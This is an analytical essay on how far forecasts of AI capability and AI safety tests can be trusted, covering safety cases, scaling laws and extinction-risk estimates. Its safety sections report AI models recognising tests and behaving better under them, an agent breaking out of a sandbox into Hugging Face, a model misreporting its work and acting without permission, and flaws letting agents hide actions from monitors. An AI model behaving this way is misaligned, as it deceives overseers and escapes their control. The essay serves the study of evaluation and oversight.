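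Developers change the conditions of use as well. A model that could only write text when they tested it may later get access to a user's email, bank account or company servers. The earlier test can't have measured how often the model misuses that access.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to do harm. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is 0.1% over a task of 10 steps and 9.5% over a task of 1,000. The rate per step may also rise in a long task, for instance if the model meets an obstacle and keeps trying ways around it.

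*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited use by OpenAI's own staff, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents, reasoning that a test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

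That finding comes from comparing tests with real use, as validation requires, although the company scored both itself. It is evidence that the tests predict the direction correctly, but they could still give the wrong rate. A developer could check the rate by publishing a prediction before release, such as 2 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks, and then examining a random sample of real tasks. If reviewers found 50 such actions in 500,000 tasks, the true rate would be about 10 per 100,000, five times the prediction. The reviewers would have to examine tasks that automatic monitoring had not flagged as well as those it had, or they would leave out every failure that the monitoring missed.

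### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the cars' emissions on the road, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

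An AI model may learn to make a similar distinction without being programmed to, because many safety tests look artificial. The company in the scenario may be obviously fictional, or a secret password may be suspiciously easy to find. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

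A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. But researchers can count only the cases where a model shows some sign of this awareness, so they may underestimate how common it is.

If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on which tests it recognises. If it recognised a random fifth of 10,000 trials and behaved perfectly in those, the other 8,000 would still be informative, and the bound on its failure rate would rise only from 3 to about 3.7 in 10,000. But if the recognised fifth included every trial in which it would otherwise have done harm, a perfect score would provide no information about that harm. The second case is more worrying because scenarios that could lead a model to do something dangerous often look the most like tests.

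A model that recognises a test will usually look safer than it is, so a bad result is still informative, although a model might also misbehave in a dramatic scenario because it takes it for fiction. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could act on those failures without knowing exactly how often they would have occurred in public use.

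### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be cut off from the outside world. These tests rely on a forecast that the sandbox will contain the agent. That forecast failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the attack happened as an OpenAI model tried to complete a task.

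A bound such as 3 in 10,000 does not help when a test's isolation fails, because it describes how often a model fails in trials where failures are assumed to harm nobody. Without isolation, the test is a real use of the model, under whatever conditions exist outside.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines sandboxes with monitoring, training for safer behaviour and other controls, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or raise an alarm.

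If three layers of protection each fail once in 100 attempts, independently of each other, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But a single cause can defeat several layers. For example, an agent that gains control of a computer may also be able to switch off the monitoring on it. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in plans to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of it. Nobody could show by experiment that the versions failed independently at the very low failure rates required, and the arguments for assuming independence were not strong enough.

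OpenAI had introduced stricter network isolation and continuous security testing by 18 August, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In September, a research model still used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

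Such an exercise is much better than assuming that a sandbox works, but it covers only the attacks those agents could find, and a more capable model may find others. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, also reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That would have weakened a safeguard and biased the statistics, since the company can't count failures in actions it never sees. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

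### Safety cases

All these assumptions are easy to overlook in a table of test results, but a safety case puts them in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an argument, set out in steps and backed by evidence, that a particular way of releasing a system is acceptably safe. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic's researchers adopted, also limits the argument to a given application and environment, so a case for a chat model doesn't automatically cover the same model with access to a bank account.

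The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model will cause no more than 30 serious incidents in 10 million uses. The model passed 10,000 trials without a harmful action, so the developer expects at most 3,000 such actions in 10 million uses. A monitor caught all 300 harmful actions that testers staged, so its miss rate is probably no more than 1%. If both bounds hold, the monitor should miss at most 30 harmful actions (1% of 3,000). Each bound has 95% confidence, so the developer can have at least 90% confidence that both hold.

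The figure of 30 depends on three assumptions: real users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the model behaves the same way outside tests, and the monitor catches real incidents as easily as staged ones. If any of these is false, the figure may be far too low, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades, but not always well. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers can still learn from those industries, and criticise how alignment researchers have used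 safety cases so far.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

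Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would set thresholds that block further training and track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and monitor the agents during training. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If staff failed to acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

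The guidelines cover training but not internal use or public release. Training and testing are still a sensible place to start, because the Hugging Face incident happened before any release. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. Mowshowitz didn't know whether the proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a very large improvement.

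Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a training run through. But all the reviewers in the proposal are senior people at the company that wants to train the model, so they may share its assumptions. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince a regulator. The METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in an AI company's safeguards, and their findings would be more useful if they could also check the fixes.

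### Probabilities of catastrophe

Anthropic's researchers think a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but no test can measure that probability directly. People who advise governments often go further and estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a given number of decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound method for estimating these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident inductively, from the record of accidents among many similar drivers. For extinction by AI, forecasters have looked to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which provide little information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are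 so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

A deductive estimate uses a theory of how the event would come about. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids this way. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

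That leaves subjective estimates, which are a forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. The top quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while the bottom quarter of the other group gave figures close to zero. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

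A forecaster's past record can't show whether they exaggerate small risks, because doing so barely worsens their score. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event with a true chance of one in a million overestimates it by a factor of 10,000, but this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

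They conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify restricting AI development, since a state owes the people burdened by a restriction an explanation they could accept. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones with clear outcomes, where forecasters can build a track record.

Defenders of such estimates reply that governments have to decide something. An official who does nothing because the risk is "negligible" has also made an estimate, but a vaguer one. Publishing a number lets other people see how it changes with new evidence. In a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase that risk. They had recommended policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether policies shouldn't also do good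 if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a policy would cut the probability of a £10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the policy costs £1 billion, it is worth having as long as the probability is above 0.1%, so people who believe 0.38% and people who believe 3% can both support it. At £100 billion, the probability would have to be above 10%, so both groups should reject it. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the policy costs around £10 billion, where the threshold is 1%. If someone treats extinction as an unlimited loss, however, every policy with any chance of preventing it is worth its cost, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. The assumed reduction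 of a tenth is also a guess, and it affects the result as much as the probability does.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. A forecaster might say 1% because she expects governments to act in time, and a minister who took her number as a reason not to act would have misread it. An estimate of AI risk would be more useful to the minister if it were conditional, like a climate projection, with one probability if a policy is adopted and another if it isn't.

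## Criteria for judging forecasts of AI capability and safety

A minister who hears that AI will automate research by 2028 probably can't check the simulation behind the date, but she can ask what the forecast has in common with others whose record she knows. The table compares the eight cases on six features that affect how trustworthy a forecast is.

| Case | Known governing relation | Repeatable tests | Stable measure | Predictable inputs | Response to the forecast | Use inside tested range |
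|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Yes, apart from turbulence | Yes | Yes | Mostly | None | Mostly |
| Weather and climate | Yes, apart from clouds | Daily for weather, rarely for climate | Yes | For days ahead, but not for emissions | None for weather, possible for emissions | Mostly for weather, no for climate |
| Phillips curve | No | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Strong | Not once policy changes |
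| Financial markets | Only in part, as in option hedging | Daily | Yes | Rarely | Strong and fast | Until traders change their behaviour |
| AI scaling laws | No, only fitted curves | Yes, on small models | Yes for loss, less so for task scores | For the next training run, not for years ahead | None on loss, possible on spending | No, but some extrapolations have worked |
| METR's time horizon | No | With each leading model | No | Uses only the date | Possible, unmeasured | No |
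| AI 2027 timeline model | No | No, there is one arrival date | No | No | Possible, unmeasured | No |
| AI safety tests | No | Yes | Only if models behave the same when tested | No, users and tools change | Strong, because users adapt | Rarely |

Whether a system is physical or adaptive is a poor guide to whether to trust a forecast about it. The two kinds of system do differ in how they respond to forecasts, since a forecast can change how traders and employers behave but not how air flows over a wing. But the Sleipner A platform sank even though nobody disputed the laws of mechanics that applied to it, while banks can test their estimates of daily losses against real losses, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's training loss from a fitted curve with no settled theory behind it. In most of the successful cases, somebody had tested the model many times under conditions close to those of its use.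 The GPT-4 forecast is the main exception, since it extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000.

When a system includes people, it is harder to tell whether a model of it is being used outside its tested range. An aircraft designer leaves that range by choosing a new kind of wing, but a fund can leave it while trading the same shares with the same model, because other funds have copied its strategy. This probably happened in August 2007.

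The criteria below come from these successes and failures. A reader can apply each of them without understanding the forecaster's code.

### A target that can be resolved

A forecast about AI should be specific enough that people who disagree about it can agree in advance on what evidence would show it was right. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work, fail this test. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain part of this gap by noting that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology.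 They add that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasts of a test score also need rules about which results count, because those rules can change the answer. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his research group released. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the record on 30 June 2023 as 69.6%. The researchers who set that record also had a method that did about 10% better, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded.

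### A measure that keeps its scale

A score should mean the same thing when a forecast comes due as when it was made. Readers can check whether the test has changed versions since then and, if so, whether anyone ran the same AI systems on both. Costa recommends choosing these shared systems deliberately, so that they cover the whole range of old scores. It also matters how the scores are expressed. For six systems that took both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa found that the gap between two systems' percentage scores was typically about 31% wider on the new test. The gap hardly changed when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

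Developers can also raise a score without making an AI system better at the underlying tasks. In 2025 Meta entered LM Arena, a public leaderboard, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style. Sarma and colleagues note that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

People's own impressions of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason for caution about forecasts that rely on employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts now partly do.

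### Out-of-sample success against a simple baseline

Forecasts should be published before the outcome, and their errors should be reported alongside those of a simple rule. Several such records now exist for AI. The best known comes from a contest that Steinhardt's group ran in 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

When the forecasters made their predictions, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that their central prediction for 30 June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. The prediction was 37.6 percentage points too low. A forecast of no change would have been 43.4 points too low, so the forecasters' error was only 13% smaller than this baseline's.

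The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%. One outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecasters understood the pace of progress, but it is better evidence that they were overconfident, because they had treated a score that high as almost impossible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give on some questions, but that can't fully explain their overconfidence. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

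The forecasters' errors on the contest's other three benchmarks were smaller and were not all in the same direction. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. They also somewhat underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat overestimated progress at classifying images altered to fool the system.

A year later, Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He put himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records on other kinds of question), and finally Hypermind's forecasters. He was judging his own work, and on only two benchmarks. Because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, he had to compare its forecasts with Metaculus's predictions for 2024.

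One tournament forecast had already failed. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The record reached 69.6% in June 2023 and could not fall after that. The superforecasters had apparently missed a 50.3% result that came out around the time their forecasts were due. They raised their forecast in the later stage.

Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his score, which few forecasters do. Before the 2023 results, he listed where he expected improvements to come from. He identified most of the sources correctly but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. Publishing the reasons for a forecast partly addresses Saur's worry about models that are right for the wrong reason, because others can then check the reasons too.

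Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast with the results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, forecasters predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they were 20 points too low. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. The starting score on OSWorld was 24.5%, so their error was 74% smaller than that of a no-change forecast. Since scores rise every year, a fairer baseline would extend the previous year's trend.

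### Stated limits of extrapolation

A forecaster should say how far her model has been tested and how far beyond that her forecast goes. If she predicts that AI will complete month-long projects, which take 167 hours, she might report that the longest task in the test took 30 hours. If she predicts AGI in 2040, she might report that her scored forecasts were for one year ahead and this one is for fourteen.

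It is not clear how well a forecaster's accuracy over one year predicts their accuracy over longer periods. The 2021 contest gives a little evidence, because the forecasters also predicted the MATH score for 2025. They expected just over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but AI systems essentially reached that level in 2022. Forecasts that were never scored have done no better. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier ones that had already failed.

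Sarma and colleagues doubt that forecasters who are accurate on short-term, well-defined questions will also be accurate on distant, vaguer ones. AI systems' scores next year depend largely on methods that developers already use, whereas the arrival of AGI may depend on methods nobody has invented. A bad short-term record still counts against a forecaster, since someone overconfident about next year is probably overconfident about 2040 too, but a good record is weaker evidence in her favour.

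Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments for forecasting AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records improved the forecasts in a US government-sponsored tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Nobody has yet worked out how to extend this weighting to questions that take decades to resolve.

The Forecasting Research Institute is building a longer record by regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. The members disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

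In the survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers of any panel survey should check how the question was worded as well as the median. People can at least score this forecast, because it has a near date and a defined test.

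### Sensitivity to assumptions

One test of a forecast is how much it changes when its most important assumption varies within a plausible range. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model estimated when developers could afford the computing power to train a system comparable to the human brain, and its median date for AGI was around 2050. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers count.

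Suppose the estimate of the training compute needed is 1,000 times too low. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold each year, which is about the rate since 2010, the error delays the date by

ln(1,000) / ln(5) = 4.3 years

If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the same error delays it by about 20 years. So a reader can't judge the effect of one assumption without knowing the others. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a result gets the top grade for robustness only if the modellers know how it responds to most of the parameters, including most of the important ones.

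### Stated conditions and reactions

A forecaster should name the conditions her forecast depends on, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, and say what would count as breaking them. She should also say how people may react to the forecast itself. A reader can ask her for two dates, one if governments and companies ignore the forecast and one if they act on it. If she cannot say which would be earlier, she doesn't know how her forecast would affect events, and she should widen her range. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to also estimate how the date would change under particular policies. They think officials have neglected forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

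### Independent replication

Someone with no stake in the result should have repeated the measurement or rerun the model. Under NASA's standard, a model gets the top grade for review only if independent reviewers reproduce the validation results. Few AI forecasts have had anything close to this level of review. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated *Biological Anchors*, although critics have examined its main assumptions.

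Funding from an AI developer can compromise a test even when the scores are calculated correctly. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. That doesn't show that OpenAI misused the solutions, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score than they had thought.

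Costa proposes that anyone who publishes a dated AI forecast should report six things:

1. what exactly the forecast predicts, and for which systems or people
2. the benchmark, its version, any changes to its questions, and how the forecaster linked old scores to new ones
3. the exact AI model, its tools, its computing budget for each answer, and who or what graded it
4. the cases in which both the supposed cause and the result are known, and how the forecaster dealt with gaps
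5. where the data came from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has repeated the measurements
6. a backtest whose rules the forecaster fixed beforehand

This list sets a stricter standard for measurement than most published forecasts meet. However, it has no item for how people may react or how the forecast date changes with each assumption, so a forecaster could complete it and still omit two of the largest sources of error in AI forecasts.

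### Evidence scaled to the stakes

How strictly to apply the criteria depends on the decision. NASA developed its standard after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a program they had tested only on far smaller debris to estimate the damage from a piece of foam.

NASA rates each use of a model on two five-step scales. One is the consequence of a bad decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The other is the model's influence on the decision, from negligible, when there are plenty of data from the real system, to controlling, when there is no other information. A model should meet the whole standard if its influence is controlling and the consequences are at least moderate, or if its influence is at least moderate and the consequences could be catastrophic.

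The standard also grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on several factors. For validation, a model gets 1 if its concept suits the problem, 2 if its results agree with measurements from a similar system, and 3 if its results agree with the real system in a representative environment. To get 4, its results must agree with the real system in the real operating environment across the whole range of use. The arrival date in the AI 2027 timeline model would get 1 at most, because there is no measurement to compare it with. NASA advises against combining the grades, so perfectly checked code can't make up for missing validation.

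An official facing a decision with catastrophic stakes can't quickly improve a model's validation, but she can reduce the model's influence. For example, she could base safety rules mainly on what AI systems have already done in tests, and use the timeline only to decide how urgently to write them. Under NASA's scheme, the decision leaves the strictest category once the model's influence is minor. She may also decide to act on weak evidence because waiting would be worse. The grades allow this, but they make it harder for anyone to present the evidence to her as strong.

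### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about the arrival of AGI. They give a high rating to trends in compute, to capital investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws gets a medium rating, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get a low one. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much compute went into many AI models, but they can't work out from this what the next model will be able to do.

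The high rating for investment is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the companies investing most often make the boldest forecasts, and may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind. The shift in dates is also less independent than it looks, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all react to the same new AI models and can read one another's forecasts. The low rating for specific dates is much easier to accept.

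Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the RAND text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team checked and revised it, correcting false references, outdated facts and overconfident claims, and saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots that are hard to see in a draft. RAND disclosed all this, so readers can allow for it.

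### The four AI cases

The next table applies the seven criteria to the AI forecasts.

| Criterion | AI scaling laws | METR's time horizon | AI 2027 timeline model | AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target that can be resolved | Yes, loss on a chosen text | Yes, for a fixed task suite and a fixed rule on cheating | Partly, since a "superhuman coder" would be hard to confirm | Only with an agreed way to count harmful actions in use |
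| Measure that keeps its scale | Yes for loss, often not for task scores | No | No, it depends on METR's measure | Doubtful if models recognise tests |
| Out-of-sample success against a baseline | Yes for loss | Beat no change, but was much too slow | Unknown for the arrival date | Some in simulated use, little in real use |
| Stated limits | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Known sensitivity to assumptions | Partly | Largely | Yes, and it is very large | Partly |
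| Stated conditions and reactions | Same training method, with spending left open | The trend continues, with reactions left out | Conditions stated, reactions unmeasured | Users and tools often change |
| Independent replication | Yes for Chinchilla, no for GPT-4 | Little | Outsiders have rerun the code but can't confirm the dates | Only beginning |

Scaling laws perform best, but mainly at predicting loss. To tell a government when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, a forecaster has to infer loss from compute, test scores from loss, performance on long tasks from test scores, and performance in real jobs from performance on long tasks. If each inference has an 80% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all four are correct is only 41%. The forecast could still come true if one were wrong, but partly by luck.

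METR and the AI Futures Project do much better on openness than on evidence. A forecaster who hid her assumptions would appear to have made fewer mistakes, so readers should consider how many people have been able to look for faults in a forecast before counting the known ones against it.

### Planning without a trusted date

A forecaster can meet most of these criteria on the day she publishes, because she can define the target, state the limits, vary the assumptions and list the conditions without waiting for an outcome. Only out-of-sample success necessarily takes time. The criteria come from mature fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters had decades to improve, while AI may change a great deal before anyone can validate a ten-year forecast of it. Until then, a government can still judge the forecast by the other criteria.

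Sarma and colleagues also propose a use for forecasts that fail. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. On this view, a government can use AI 2027 as one of several scenarios to identify which agencies would be unprepared, even if nobody can validate the date.

Some preparations are worthwhile on almost any timeline, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Others, such as strict emergency rules, make sense only if powerful AI is close. Imposing such rules too early may protect large companies from smaller rivals and hold back useful research. Sarma and colleagues concede that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Scenario planning doesn't solve that problem, because a government with a limited budget still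 needs a rough idea of which scenarios are more likely.

One proposal for avoiding reliance on a date is to name observable events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Under this proposal, each event would lead to a review rather than an automatic response, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and what each one meant was open to dispute.

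Such a review can still come too late. Suppose a government needs 18 months to build a testing centre and wants it ready when AI has a 50% chance of completing a two-week (80-hour) project. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold during construction, so construction has to start when the horizon is about 3.5 hours. If it doubles every 207 days, construction can start at about 13 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. The government would have had to start around then on the slower trend, and would already have been late on the faster one. Planners who avoid choosing a date still have to estimate how fast AI is improving and how long preparations will take.
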